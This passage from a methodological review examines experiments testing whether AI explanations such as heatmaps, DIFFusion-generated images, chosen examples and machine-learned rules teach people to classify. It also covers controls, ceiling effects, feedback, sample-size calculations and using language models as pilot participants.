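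The paper also has a table of "test accuracy" for discriminative attributes, which a program computed without testing people. An attribute is a feature such as a striped wing or a yellow belly, and it is discriminative if only one of the two species has it. For each explanation, the program identified the attribute that contributed most to the change in the classifier's decision, then checked it against the attributes that CUB lists for each species. The attribute was discriminative in 74.5% of cases for the new method, 67.0% for the method of Goyal and colleagues and 46.7% for SCOUT.

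This check had no participants. It measures whether an explanation points to a real difference between the birds, not whether anyone would learn from it. SCOUT scored 20 points below the method of Goyal and colleagues here, yet with random pairs the two methods taught people about equally well. The check used a different classifier from the teaching study, which could explain some of the discrepancy.

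### Teaching with generated images

The bird studies all highlighted parts of real photographs. Chiquier, Avrech and colleagues (2025), in *Teaching Humans Subtle Differences with DIFFusion*, generated new images instead. Their system turns the monarch butterfly in a photograph into a viceroy but keeps the pose and background the same, so anything that changes should be a difference between the species. Learners watch a video of the change.

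The system represents each photograph as a list of numbers, *c*, that describes its content. It averages the lists for all the viceroys and for all the monarchs, and adds the difference between the averages to the monarch that it is changing:

new c = c + ω × (average viceroy − average monarch).

The number *ω* sets how strong the change is. A diffusion model, which generates images by gradually removing noise, then redraws the photograph from the new list. It starts from noise that would have reproduced the original, so most of the picture stays the same.

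The researchers tested people on butterflies and on simulated images of black holes. The black hole images came from two kinds of simulation, MAD and SANE, which differ in their assumptions about the magnetic field. Experts have no established list of visual differences between the two. The generated images suggested that MAD black holes have a more prominent bright ring and SANE ones have more even wisps of light. The paper also presents generated retina images that add or remove signs of disease, but the researchers did not test whether these teach people anything.

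Thirty student volunteers with no prior knowledge of either subject formed three groups of ten. Everyone studied for three minutes, then classified 50 images, 25 from each class. The first group spent all three minutes on labelled images. The other two groups spent one minute on those images and two minutes on videos, made with DIFFusion for one group and an older editing method for the other. The table gives the mean accuracy and standard deviation for each group.

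| Study material | Black holes | Butterflies |
|---|---|---|
| Labelled images only | 78.6% ± 13.7 | 61.6% ± 22.8 |
| Labelled images and videos from the older method | 77.2% ± 11.5 | 62.8% ± 16.8 |
| Labelled images and DIFFusion videos | 90.8% ± 4.8 | 87.8% ± 10.4 |

People taught with DIFFusion scored higher than people taught with labelled images alone, by 12.2 points for black holes (*p* = 0.016) and 26.2 points for butterflies (*p* = 0.004). Each group had only ten people, so the sizes of these effects are uncertain. The 95% confidence intervals, calculated from the means and standard deviations, run from about 2 to 22 points for black holes and 9 to 43 for butterflies. The statistical evidence is still stronger than in the bird studies.

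The group taught with the older method had the same schedule and format as the DIFFusion group but did no better than people who only saw labelled images, so watching videos of changing images was not enough to improve scores. In the published figures, the DIFFusion group scored 13.6 points higher than the older method's group for black holes and 25 points higher for butterflies, differences of about 3.5 and 4 standard errors. The researchers showed only edits that had changed an automatic classifier's answer, so the older method's failed edits did not put its group at a disadvantage.

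The study isolates the quality of the generated images fairly well, but it doesn't show that people need generated images. A fourth group could have studied photographs of real monarchs and viceroys side by side in matching poses, similar to those Goyal and colleagues used. If that group had also scored close to 88%, carefully selected real photographs would have been enough.

People who saw only labelled images of the butterflies had a mean score of 61.6% with a standard deviation of 22.8, so some of them probably scored below the 50% expected by chance. Someone who has noticed the line across a viceroy's wings but mixes up the two names could get nearly every answer wrong. In a group of ten, one person who scores 10% instead of 90% lowers the average by 8 points. Researchers can look for scores far below chance or, if remembering the names is not part of the skill, keep one labelled example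 of each class on the screen during the test.

DIFFusion's edits come from averages of two collections of photographs, not from a classifier's decisions, so the experiment doesn't test whether people understand a model. Any bias in the photographs also becomes part of what people are taught. When Chiquier and colleagues used the system on two grasses, squirreltail from dry places and Canada wild rye from humid ones, it changed the background more than the plant. A learner could conclude that the background distinguishes the grasses, and she would score well on a test with photographs from the same collection. To catch this mistake, researchers would need test photographs that show each grass against the other's usual background.

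## Teaching with selected examples and written rules

In the experiments with birds and butterflies, people learned from highlighted or altered images. The same kind of test also works when the explanation is a set of examples or a written rule.

### How a program chooses the next example

*Interpretable and Pedagogical Examples* (Milli, Abbeel and Mordatch, 2017) used pictures that vary in size, colour, shape and border. A hidden rule involves one, two or three of these properties, and the learner sees only pictures that fit it. If the rule is "red" and the first picture is a large red square with no border, fourteen rules still fit: four with one property, six with two and four with three. The value of the next picture depends on how many of these rules it eliminates.

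| Next picture | Properties shared with the first | Rules that still fit |
|---|---|---|
| Large red square with a border | Size, colour, shape | 7 |
| Small red square with a border | Colour, shape | 3 |
| Small red circle with a border | Colour | 1 |

A teacher that keeps track of the remaining rules chooses the small red circle, which leaves only the rule "red". A teacher that picked red pictures at random would choose an equally informative one a sixth of the time.

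This calculation assumes a learner who never forgets a picture or misreads one. Mac Aodha and colleagues instead reduce a hypothesis's weight each time it gets an image wrong. In the two-class version, each hypothesis gives an image *x* a score *h(x)*, whose sign is the predicted class and whose size is the confidence. The correct label *y* is +1 or −1. After a wrong prediction, the program multiplies the hypothesis's weight by

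1 / (1 + exp(−α h(x) y)).

The researchers set *α* to 0.5, so a hypothesis that is wrong with a score of 2 keeps 27% of its weight, and one that is wrong with a score of 0.2 keeps 48%.

For example, suppose that a learner is equally likely to believe any of three things about viceroy butterflies: they have a dark band (correct), they are large (wrong for 40% of photographs), or they sit on flowers (wrong for 50%). Her expected error is 30%. If each wrong hypothesis errs with a score of 2, the program can calculate her expected error after each possible photograph:

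- A photograph that contradicts only "large" lowers it to 27%.
- A photograph that contradicts only "on flowers" lowers it to 24%.
- A photograph that contradicts both lowers it to 16%.

The program shows the third photograph. Another one like it would lower the expected error to 6%.

The real program took its 100 hypotheses from an image classifier's internal features, not from people. Using them meant assuming that images with similar features in the classifier also look alike to a person.

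### Separating the images from the heatmaps

Mac Aodha and colleagues found that the older selection method, STRICT, tended to pick unusual images. Their own method, EXPLAIN, also favours images that resemble others of their class and have heatmaps that are easy to read. They tested it on crowd workers, with about 40 people for each combination of method and subject. The subjects were five species of butterfly, three types of retina scan and three handwritten Chinese characters. Everyone saw 20 teaching images and then classified 20 test images without feedback.

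| Subject | Random images | Random images with heatmaps | Images chosen by STRICT | EXPLAIN: chosen images with heatmaps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Butterflies | 65.2% | 67.3% | 65.0% | 68.3% |
| Retina scans | 51.1% | 62.6% | 64.6% | 72.4% |
| Chinese characters | 47.1% | 58.9% | 51.9% | 46.4% |
| Chinese characters, revised | – | – | 53.1% | 65.4% |

The first two columns show the effect of the heatmaps, because both groups saw random images. Heatmaps added 2 percentage points for butterflies, 12 for retina scans and 12 for Chinese characters. The first and third columns show the effect of the choice of images, which made almost no difference for butterflies but added 14 points for retina scans and 5 for characters. EXPLAIN and STRICT chose different images, so the gap between them reflects both the heatmaps and the choice of images.

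EXPLAIN had the highest score for butterflies and retina scans, but the butterfly result is weak. It beat random images with heatmaps by one point, and the paper reports no significance tests. With 40 people per group and 20 answers each, the margin of error for the difference would be at least 4.7 points, even if everyone had the same ability. Two of the five butterfly species are easy to recognise. Someone who always got those two right and guessed among the other three would score about 60%, so none of the methods taught people much about the three similar species.

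The lead of almost 8 points over STRICT for retina scans is more convincing, but if people's scores had a standard deviation of 18 points, the margin of error would also be about 8 points.

For Chinese characters, EXPLAIN did worse than random images. Its fourth teaching image was an atypical version of the character for "grass", and most learners got it wrong. They also did worse on that character in the test. Everyone taught with EXPLAIN saw the same sequence, so one bad choice affected the whole group, while each person taught with random images saw a different sequence.

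The researchers then had 51 crowd workers group the characters by appearance, and built new hypotheses from these groups. They also judged by hand which heatmaps were easy to read. With both changes, EXPLAIN reached 65.4%, the best result for this subject. This suggests that a teaching program needs a realistic model of what people find similar. But the researchers made both changes after seeing the failure, and tested them together on the same characters, so the result needs confirmation on a new subject.

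### Teaching success as a measure of interpretability

Milli and colleagues taught people for a different reason, which was to test whether a person could make sense of the examples a neural network chose. They trained a teacher network to choose examples and a student network to guess the concept from them. If the two networks train together, they can develop a private code, in which a picture of a giraffe means "dog", that the student learns from perfectly well but that would teach a person nothing.

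The researchers solved this by training the student on random examples first, then training the teacher to help that fixed student. The teacher then chose pairs of pictures that had only the required properties in common, like the two red shapes, 87% of the time, compared with 36% for random pairs and zero when the networks trained together.

Two experiments then tested the teacher's examples on people. In the first, 60 people learned ten concepts, each a set of lines whose lengths clustered around two values. Half saw two random examples of each concept, and half saw two chosen by the teacher. Everyone then rated how likely five new lines were to belong to the concept, and got credit for it only if all five ratings were on the correct side. People who saw the teacher's examples got 18% of the concepts right, compared with 8% for those who saw random examples (*p* < 0.001).

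In the second experiment, 80 people learned rules such as "red" from two pictures and then classified four new ones. Those who saw the teacher's examples scored 76%, compared with 71% for those who saw random examples (*p* < 0.001). Each person gave 40 answers, so the teacher's group got about two more right on average.

The low scores in the first experiment seem to come partly from a wrong assumption about the learner. Many people thought lines between the two example lengths were likely to belong, as they would if the lengths clustered around a single value, but the student network had learned to expect two clusters.

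Both results show that the chosen examples taught people better than random ones. But the experiments had no group taught by networks that had trained together, so they don't show that separate training made the teacher more interpretable to people. People can also learn the concept without understanding the teacher's strategy. For example, someone can conclude that the rule is "red" without noticing why the teacher chose a small circle as the second picture.

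Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2023), in *Bridging the Human-AI Knowledge Gap*, tried to teach experts something new. They looked for concepts inside AlphaZero, a chess program that learned by playing against itself, and kept those they could teach to another network through example positions. Four top grandmasters solved a set of positions, studied AlphaZero's moves in them, and then solved new positions based on the same concepts. All four did better on the new positions than on the first set.

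The study had no control group, so the improvement could have other causes. The final positions may have been easier, or the grandmasters may have got used to the kind of puzzle. They may also have learned to expect moves in AlphaZero's style without grasping a specific concept. A second group could have studied AlphaZero's moves in unrelated positions before taking the same final test. With so few grandmasters available, each could instead have studied half of the concepts and taken a test on all of them. If different grandmasters studied different halves, better results on the studied concepts would be evidence that the lessons worked.

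### Rules that people can apply

With a written rule, the learner doesn't have to work out the pattern. Muggleton and colleagues used such rules to define comprehensibility in *Ultra Strong Machine Learning* (2018). A program's comprehensibility to a group of people is their average accuracy in classifying new material after briefly studying the program. *Explanatory machine learning for sequential human teaching* (Ai, Langer and colleagues, 2022) states explicitly that people must answer without looking at the explanation again.

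The definition resembles a school reading test. A participant might read a short program that contains these statements:

- *p(X, Y)* is true if *p1(X, Z)* and *p1(Z, Y)* are true.
- *p1(X, Y)* is true if X is the father or the mother of Y.
- John is Mary's father, and Mary is Harry's mother.

The reader has to decide whether *p(John, Harry)* is true. It is, because *p1* means "parent" and *p* means "grandparent", but the reader has to work out these meanings. In their first experiment, Muggleton and colleagues found that both anonymous names like these and the complexity of the program affect comprehension. A test of how well people understand machine-written rules therefore also measures the effect of the names in them.

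In the second experiment, participants could not learn a relational concept from examples alone, but could correctly apply a definition that a program had learned. This fits the standard that the computer scientist Donald Michie proposed in 1988 for an "ultra-strong" learning system, which can teach people what it has learned so that they do better than people who study only the training data.

### When explanations make people worse

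A machine-written rule can also lower people's scores. Ai, Muggleton and colleagues (2020), in *Beneficial and Harmful Explanatory Machine Learning*, call an explanation harmful if people who study it do worse than people who learn from the same examples without it.

In one experiment, people learned to play a disguised version of noughts and crosses, in which players claim territories on three islands. Participants chose moves in 15 positions, trained on nine, and then faced rotated or flipped versions of the first 15. During training, everyone learned which of two moves was correct. One group also saw words and pictures based on rules that a program had learned.

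The rule for winning in two moves is to make a move that gives you two pairs and your opponent none. A pair is two of a player's marks in a line whose third square is empty. Your opponent can block only one pair, so you win with the other. The rule for winning in three moves is longer, with five linked parts, and requires you to think further ahead.

The researchers explain the mixed effects with a "cognitive window", which sets two limits on a useful rule. The first is how much people can learn. They estimate the number of possible rule sets that a learner can search as

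B = mⁿ p^((1 + j)n),

where *m* is the number of templates for a rule, *p* is the number of terms, *j* is the largest number of conditions in a rule and *n* is the number of rules that people can take in. With four templates, five terms and two conditions, numbers chosen here only as an illustration, there are 500 possibilities for one rule, 250,000 for two and about 31 trillion for five. If the explanation exceeds the limit, people remember only part of it and make mistakes when they apply it.

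The second limit is the effort of using the rule, which Ai, Muggleton and colleagues estimate by counting the symbols a person would have to keep in mind at each step. They expect no benefit if applying the rule takes as much effort as solving the problem from basic knowledge. Counting pairs is useful because it saves the player from working through every possible reply.

In their experiments, people whose explanations fell within the window did significantly better than people who learned alone, and those whose explanations fell outside it did significantly worse. This is good evidence that an accurate explanation can do harm. The account of when it does harm is harder to test, because the first limit depends on the group of people, and the researchers judged whether a rule exceeded it partly by whether participants could recall the whole rule. To predict harm, they would need to measure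 the limit with one group and test it on another.

### The order of lessons

The 2022 study tested whether explanations and the order of lessons help people learn to sort. Participants arranged fruits by weight, using a balance that compared two at a time. They also learned to merge two sorted rows into one, a step in an efficient sorting method. Half learned merging before sorting, and the rest learned sorting first. In each group, only some participants saw explanations of merging based on machine-learned rules.

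The researchers recruited 124 people and gave them a reasoning test. They analysed only the 79 whose scores were within one standard deviation of the average. This made the groups more alike, but it excluded the strongest and weakest reasoners, who might have responded differently to the explanations.

People who learned merging first sorted significantly better in the final test (*p* = 0.001). Merging may have given them a useful building block, but they also took the test soon after practising sorting, while those who learned sorting first had a merging lesson and test in between. Ai, Langer and colleagues acknowledge that such position effects are hard to eliminate.

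Explanations had no significant effect on merging or sorting scores. The researchers had predicted no benefit for merging, because the rule offered no shortcut over the basic method, and they count this result as support for the cognitive window. The support is weak because the study could easily have missed a small benefit. With about 40 people in each group, it had an 80% chance of detecting a difference only if that difference was at least 0.63 standard deviations.

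The researchers also compared people's weighings with 24 versions of known sorting algorithms. Among the 20 people who learned merging first with explanations, the number who used something like quicksort, an efficient algorithm, rose from 7 in training to 13 in the test (*p* = 0.031). Answers that used it also scored higher than that group's other answers. The researchers took this as evidence that explanations helped people adopt better strategies. But they looked at several algorithms in each group and reported the most distinctive changes, so this finding needs to be tested in a new experiment, with the expected strategy specified beforehand.

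### Wording, detail and effort

A written explanation can also account for a single decision. In *Features of Explainability*, Warren, Keane and Byrne (2022) had 127 people predict an app's decisions about whether someone was over the legal alcohol limit for driving. Accuracy was 59.0% in the control group, 61.4% with causal explanations, which give the reason for the decision (such as the number of drinks), and 63.6% with counterfactual ones.

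The counterfactual group was significantly more accurate than the control group, though by only 4.6 points, and was not significantly more accurate than the causal group. Participants were predicting the app's decisions, so the experiment both taught them about alcohol and tested how well they could simulate the app.

Saribatur, Langer and Schmid (2026), in *The Dual Role of Abstracting over the Irrelevant in Symbolic Explanations*, kept the type of explanation the same and varied its detail. Participants learned invented rules about flowers, mushrooms and cacti, such as which flowers have a scent. For each kind, they saw two positive examples with explanations, then classified six new cases without any. One group got the full explanations. The researchers shortened the others in two ways:

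- Clustering merges details that lead to the same conclusion. "Lives in water" and "lives in mud" become "lives in water or mud".
- Removal drops a detail that doesn't help to separate the cases. If every flower in the study has spiky leaves, the explanation no longer mentions them.

A second group got clustered explanations, a third got explanations with details removed, and the last group got both changes.

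Clustering improved accuracy over full explanations, both on its own (*p* = 0.009) and together with removal (*p* = 0.016), but removal alone did not. People who got both changes also answered significantly faster than those with full explanations (*p* = 0.018) and those with clustering alone (*p* = 0.017).

Saribatur and colleagues conclude that clustering aids understanding and removal reduces effort. The second claim goes beyond the results, since only the combination of the two made people significantly faster. The accuracy results are also borderline. Four groups allow six pairwise comparisons, and the reported *p*-values for accuracy appear to be uncorrected. A Bonferroni correction, which divides the 5% threshold by the number of comparisons, would require a *p* below 0.0083, and neither accuracy result is that low.

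The groups were also very unequal, with 19 people in the group with full explanations, 19 in the one with clustering, 15 in the one with removal and 44 in the one with both. These sizes add up to 97, although the analysis reportedly included 99 people. Such an uneven split would be very unlikely if each person had an equal chance of joining and finishing in each group. The researchers attribute it to the way the survey assigned people. But 54 of the 157 people who started did not finish, and if those with longer explanations dropped out more often, the remaining groups may not have been comparable.

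The removed details made no difference for the cases in the study, but they can matter for others. The full rule for scented flowers requires spiky leaves, so someone who learned the shorter version would misclassify some smooth-leaved flowers. The test included no such flowers, so it could not detect these errors. A test of shortened rules should therefore include some cases where the missing detail matters.

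## Controls, sample size and pilot runs for a teaching experiment

Suppose people who learn to identify two kinds of butterfly with heatmaps score 79% on the final test, and a control group that learns from the plain photographs scores 71%. We can conclude that the heatmaps caused the higher score only if nothing else differed between the groups. Several other things can raise a test score, and each needs its own control.

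| What can raise the score | Example | Control |
|---|---|---|
| Longer viewing | People look at a photograph for twice as long when it has a heatmap | Fix the viewing time for both groups |
| Feedback on answers | Only the heatmap group finds out which answers were wrong | Give both groups the same feedback |
| Easier images | The final test has clearer photographs than the pre-test | Swap the two sets for half of the participants |
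| Prior knowledge | Several butterfly collectors end up in one group | Assign people at random and test them before the lesson |
| Memorised items | The test repeats photographs from the lesson | Test on new photographs |
| Names that give the class away | A bird's name describes its markings | Use neutral labels, or see how well people match names to photographs without a lesson |
| Outside help | A participant shows the test photographs to an AI assistant | Supervise at least some of the participants |

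Giving every group the same viewing time removes a real benefit if heatmaps help partly by making people look longer. Researchers should still fix the time if they want to know whether people learn anything from the highlighted regions. If they want to know whether heatmaps help in practice, they can let people set their own pace, but should report how long each group took.

A newer problem is that participants can use AI during the test. *Faster Completion, Less Learning* (2026) compared maths questions susceptible to AI with questions resistant to it, before and after the release of ChatGPT. In supervised tests, students' retention on the susceptible questions fell relative to the resistant ones. In unsupervised tests it appeared to rise, and the odds of a correct answer went up by 85% in total, most likely because students used AI during the test. Crowd workers usually take tests unsupervised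 too, so they could do the same.

Exclusion rules can also make the groups unequal. In *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (2026), participants worked on 12 fraction problems, one group with an AI's help, and then everyone worked on three more alone. The AI group solved fewer of the last three and skipped more. But the researchers had removed everyone who solved fewer than 3 of the first 12, and someone in the AI group who couldn't do fractions could pass by submitting the AI's answers. The AI group may therefore have kept more weak participants, which would lower its final score even if the AI did no harm. The researchers acknowledge this problem. Experiments can avoid it by excluding people only for what they did before the lesson.

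To test whether an explanation's content matters, researchers need a control group that sees a similar-looking but uninformative explanation, like SCOUT's random highlights. A control group with no explanation doesn't show this. *Contrastive Explanations That Anticipate Human Misconceptions Can Improve Human Decision-Making Skills* (Buçinca, Swaroop and colleagues, 2024) used this kind of control with text. For one group, the AI recommended an exercise and explained why it was better than the one a typical person would choose. For another, the explanation compared the recommendation with a random alternative.

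In this experiment with 628 participants, explanations that anticipated a person's likely choice improved that person's own skill significantly more than explanations that only justified the recommendation. The explanations that anticipated choices had only a marginally significant advantage over the random comparisons, so much of the benefit may come simply from comparing two options.

### Ceiling and floor effects

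A ceiling effect occurs when a test is too easy to show a difference. If the control group scores 97%, the heatmaps can add at most 3 percentage points. A floor effect occurs when the test is too hard. If both groups score about 50% on a test with two possible answers, people may have learned something, but not enough to classify these photographs.

A ceiling can also make an explanation seem to help only some people. If heatmaps raise novices' scores from 60% to 75% and butterfly collectors' scores from 96% to 98%, the collectors may have gained less only because they had almost no room to improve.

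In a test with two classes, a reasonable target for the control group's score is around 75%, halfway between guessing and a perfect score. Mixing easy and hard images also helps, because some will then suit participants of almost any skill level.

### Help on the screen and learning that lasts

People often do better while an explanation or an AI's answer is in front of them, but they may just be using the help rather than learning from it. *Tool and Trainer?* (He, Li and colleagues, 2025) separated the two effects in an experiment with 336 medical trainees at a hospital in China. Everyone attended a 25-minute workshop on ten lung cancer cases, then judged whether 30 new scans showed cancer. Trainees were randomly assigned to have an AI's help in the workshop, the test, both or neither. The AI outlined the suspicious spot, estimated the probability of cancer and provided seven measured features.

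| | Test without AI | Test with AI |
|---|---|---|
| Workshop without AI | 67.8% | 75.5% |
| Workshop with AI | 71.0% | 81.3% |

The two scores in the top row differ by 7.7 points, which is the benefit of having the AI during the test. The two scores in the left column differ by 3.2 points (95% confidence interval 0.2 to 6.3), which is the learning that remained without the AI. A study that left the AI on in both phases and compared the result with having no AI at all would have found a gain of 13.5 points, over four times the lasting effect.

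The workshops had the same length, cases and instructor, so longer viewing probably didn't cause the result. But the trainees saw the outline, probability and features together, so the result doesn't show which of these they learned from.

Other experiments have found that help can improve people's performance without teaching them anything they can use later. In *Human-AI Conversational Behaviors Predict Unassisted Task Performance* (2026), people with an AI assistant finished a board game with 27.3 of the 64 discs, compared with 21.5 for people without one. They had no reliable advantage in later rounds without the assistant, although they rated their own success higher. Among people who had used the assistant, those who did better with it tended to do worse without it (ρ = −0.31).

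The effect of help is harder to measure when participants choose it than when researchers assign it at random. In *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development* (2026), people solving logic puzzles could request an AI's help in the middle phase. In the final phase, without AI, those who had requested help solved 3.42 items per minute and the rest solved 3.86. The help may have held them back, but people who were worse at the puzzles may also have requested it more often. The researchers used a statistical model to account for initial ability, which is a weaker safeguard against this problem than random assignment.

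In these studies, learning is usually called "lasting" if it persists for a few minutes. *Verification Learning Theory* (2026) argues for testing people months after practice, on new topics and without the assistant. A delayed test would also show whether people remember what they learned from a heatmap or only kept it in mind long enough for an immediate test. However, some people will not come back, possibly more from one group than from the other.

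### A study of 1,200 people and three species of bee

*Confident Teacher, Confident Student* measured both kinds of effect on a larger scale. Crowd workers identified three similar species of wild bee in three rounds of ten photographs. They worked alone in the first and last rounds and had an AI's help in the middle one. Of the six groups of 200 people, one saw only the AI's prediction, another saw the prediction and the AI's confidence, and the other four saw both plus an explanation. The explanation was either a set of visual concepts marked as relevant or irrelevant, or three similar training images.

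Accuracy rose in the middle round, but no more with explanations than with the prediction alone. In all six groups, accuracy in the last round was about the same as in the first. The sample was large enough to detect a modest improvement. With 200 people who each answer ten questions before and ten after, the margin of error for the average change is about 3 percentage points, counting only random variation in the answers.

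This is good evidence that seeing ten AI predictions with explanations did not make these workers better at identifying bees. It is weaker evidence that such explanations can't teach, for several reasons:

- Every group had the AI's help in the middle round. Without a group that worked alone throughout, the study can't rule out that tiredness lowered the final scores and hid some learning.
- The AI's predictions were sometimes wrong, and the paper describes no feedback about the true species. Learners had no way to tell good lessons from bad ones.
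- An example of each species was available at all times, so people already had some of the information that an explanation might have given them.
- The researchers discarded anyone with fewer than three correct answers in any round. Someone who went from two correct answers to nine would have been removed, along with people who got much worse.

The abstract also reports that explanations made people copy the AI more often, even when it was wrong. The detailed figures support this for only one type of explanation.

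| What people saw with the prediction | Agreement with wrong predictions |
|---|---|
| Nothing else | 47.3% |
| Confidence | 52.3% |
| Confidence and concepts (CoProNN) | 47.7% |
| Confidence and concepts (TCAV) | 45.3% |
| Confidence and similar images (Gradient Similarity) | 63.0% |
| Confidence and similar images (Representer Points) | 69.1% |

The group that saw only the prediction and confidence is the fairest comparison, because all four explanation groups saw the confidence too. People who saw similar images agreed with the AI's mistakes 11 to 17 points more often than this group, while people who saw concepts agreed slightly less often. Similar images may be persuasive because, when the AI mistakes one bee for another, people see three lookalikes that seem to confirm the mistake.

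People can also match the AI's wrong answer without copying it. Someone guessing among three species will match a wrong prediction a third of the time, and the photographs that misled the AI may well mislead people too. The paper doesn't report how often people gave the AI's wrong answer when they worked alone, so the amount of copying is unknown. The rates also come only from the misclassified photographs in a pool of 45.

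### Learners who can't spot the model's mistakes

Ford and Keane (2022), in *Explaining Classifications to Non-Experts*, studied how a lack of expertise affects people's ability to notice mistakes. Their 96 English-speaking participants judged a classifier's labels for handwritten digits. Some were familiar digits from the standard MNIST collection, and others were from Kannada-MNIST, which uses a script from southern India. Each label came with three similar training images as an explanation, and participants could first see what each digit normally looks like.

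| | Familiar digits | Kannada digits |
|---|---|---|
| Correct labels that people accepted | almost 100% | 90% |
| Wrong labels that people spotted | 77% | 43% |
| Helpfulness of explanations for correct labels (out of 5) | 4.77 | 4.37 |
| Helpfulness of explanations for wrong labels (out of 5) | 3.49 | 3.71 |

The percentages seem to leave out neutral ratings, since the counts for correct labels are slightly lower than the number of judgments participants made. If so, participants who gave a wrong Kannada label a non-neutral rating accepted it more often than they rejected it. They still rated the explanations for these labels as fairly helpful. They also spent no longer on these labels than on wrong labels for familiar digits, about 15 seconds in both cases.

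The same people judged both scripts, so differences between participants can't explain the gap. Ford and Keane conclude that the examples didn't help people spot mistakes in the unfamiliar script, but testing that would require a comparison with people who saw no examples, and everyone in the study saw them. The study also tested how well people judge a classifier, not whether they learned to read Kannada digits.

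The result still matters for teaching experiments, because their participants are novices by design. If the lesson includes images the classifier got wrong, many learners will accept the wrong label and learn from it. Researchers can avoid this by showing the correct label with every image, or by teaching only with images the classifier got right.

### The role of feedback

Telling people the correct answer after each case lets them check an explanation against the facts. In *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human—AI synergy*, Berger, Burton and colleagues (2026) looked for signs that this feedback matters by reanalysing 74 studies in which people worked with an AI. They compared each team's performance with that of the person or the AI alone, whichever was better, and measured the difference in standard deviations (Hedges' *g*).

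When people got explanations but no feedback, the teams did worse than the better member alone (*g* = −0.31, 95% interval −0.48 to −0.11). With both explanations and feedback, the estimate was positive but uncertain (*g* = 0.30, interval −0.18 to 0.48). Feedback made no clear difference in studies without explanations.

This pattern fits the idea that people need feedback to learn when an explanation is reliable, but the evidence is thin. Only 10 of the 74 studies gave feedback, and only four of those included explanations. None of the 74 randomly assigned people to get feedback or not, so the studies with feedback may have differed in other ways, such as having easier tasks. Also, the outcome was team performance with the AI present. Berger and colleagues call for experiments that vary feedback directly.

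A teaching experiment could test whether feedback changes how useful heatmaps are by comparing four groups: heatmaps and feedback, heatmaps only, feedback only, and neither. If heatmaps raised scores by 10 points with feedback and 2 points without it, feedback would increase their benefit by an estimated 8 points.

### How many people to recruit

The required sample size depends on the smallest effect that researchers want to detect. Goyal and colleagues found 79% accuracy with counterfactual explanations and 71% with plain feedback. Suppose that a new study wants an 80% chance of detecting a true difference of this size at the usual 5% significance level. If every answer were independent, the number of answers needed in each group would be

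n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

= 7.84 × (0.79 × 0.21 + 0.71 × 0.29) / 0.08² ≈ 455.

The 1.96 comes from the significance level and the 0.84 from the 80% chance of detection, called the power. The 26 participants in Goyal and colleagues' study gave about 800 test answers across three kinds of feedback, or roughly 270 for each. That is too few even if all the answers were independent.

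One person's answers would not be independent, because someone who has understood the difference between two birds will get most of her answers right. The correction for repeated answers in a preference survey applies here too. For *m* answers per person with correlation *ρ*, the number of answers must be multiplied by 1 + (*m* − 1)*ρ*, called the design effect. With 10 answers each and a correlation of 0.1, the design effect is 1.9, so each group needs 455 × 1.9 ≈ 865 answers, from 87 people.

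A longer test reduces the number of people needed, but with diminishing returns:

| Test questions per person | People per group if ρ = 0.1 | People per group if ρ = 0.2 |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 128 | 164 |
| 10 | 87 | 128 |
| 20 | 66 | 110 |
| 40 | 56 | 101 |

Even an endless test would require at least 46 people per group for a correlation of 0.1, or 91 for a correlation of 0.2.

Researchers can estimate *ρ* from the spread of scores in an earlier study. If the average score is *p*, the variance of people's scores is about

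p(1 − p)/m × (1 + (m − 1)ρ).

In the DIFFusion study, people who saw only labelled images answered 50 questions each. Their scores imply a correlation of about 0.1 for the black holes and 0.2 for the butterflies, but these estimates are rough because each group had only ten people. In the hospital experiment, the published standard errors imply a correlation close to zero. All the trainees judged the same 30 scans, which ranged from easy to hard, and their scores were fairly similar, so 84 people per group were enough to detect a 3.2-point effect. However, the confidence interval doesn't account for how the result might change with other scans.

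The assumed effect changes the required sample size even more than the correlation does. Published effects from small studies tend to be too large, because a study that happens to overestimate an effect is more likely to look interesting. If the true scores were 75% and 71%, each group would need about 1,930 independent answers, or 367 people answering 10 questions each. A gap of this size is realistic, since people given counterfactual explanations in the study by Warren and colleagues scored 4.6 points higher than the control group.

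Testing whether feedback changes the effect of heatmaps also takes more people. The estimate combines four averages instead of two, which doubles its variance, so each group has to be twice as large, and there are twice as many groups. Detecting an 8-point change would require about 174 people in each of the four groups, or 696 in total, compared with a total of 174 for the comparison of two groups.

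### Pilot runs with people

A pilot run is a small trial of the whole procedure. It can show that the instructions are confusing, that the lesson takes too long or that scores are close to the ceiling or floor. The bee study had a pilot with 80 people and five species. The researchers used it to set the minimum score for the main study, which focused on three species that are often confused.

A pilot estimates the size of the effect poorly. With ten people in each group and scores with a standard deviation of 18 points, the margin of error for the difference is about 16 points. Researchers who drop a method because it did badly in such a pilot may be dropping the best one. Pilot participants should not take part in the main study, since they have already had the lesson.

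### Pilot runs with language models

Language models can answer the same questions as human participants at a fraction of the cost. Kenny and colleagues tested whether 14 models would rank explanations in the same order as people did. For the teaching experiment, they used the study by Warren and colleagues, in which people did best with counterfactual explanations, then with causal ones, and worst with none.

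The models might already know the formula for blood alcohol, so the researchers invented a task with five unnamed features and a hidden rule. Each model saw five labelled examples, with or without explanations, and answered 300 test questions for each of the three conditions. The researchers compared the models' order with the human one using a rank correlation, which is 1 for the same order and −1 for the reverse.

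Three conditions can come in only six orders, so a fair amount of agreement would occur by chance.

| Rank correlation | Possible orders | Expected from 14 random orders | Models |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (exact match) | 1 | 2.3 | 8 |
| 0.5 | 2 | 4.7 | 5 |
| −0.5 | 2 | 4.7 | 1 |
| −1 | 1 | 2.3 | 0 |

A random order has a one-in-six chance of matching exactly and a one-in-two chance of correlating positively. Fourteen independent random orders would produce eight or more exact matches less than once in a thousand attempts, so the agreement is probably not luck. But the results are not independent, because six of the models came from OpenAI and all 14 saw the same five examples and answered the same questions.

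A simpler explanation for the order could also be that some conditions gave the models more information than others. The counterfactual condition repeated each example in a changed form with the opposite label, so models saw ten labelled examples instead of five. The causal condition added only a sentence about one relevant feature, and the control condition added nothing. Any learner that benefits from more information could produce this order, even if it doesn't resemble a person in other ways.

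The human order is itself uncertain, because the difference between counterfactual and causal explanations was not significant. Kenny and colleagues show why small gaps are a problem. If *μ* is the human average for a condition and *ε* is the model's error in reproducing it, the model is certain to put conditions *i* and *j* in the right order when

|ε_i − ε_j| < |μ_i − μ_j|.

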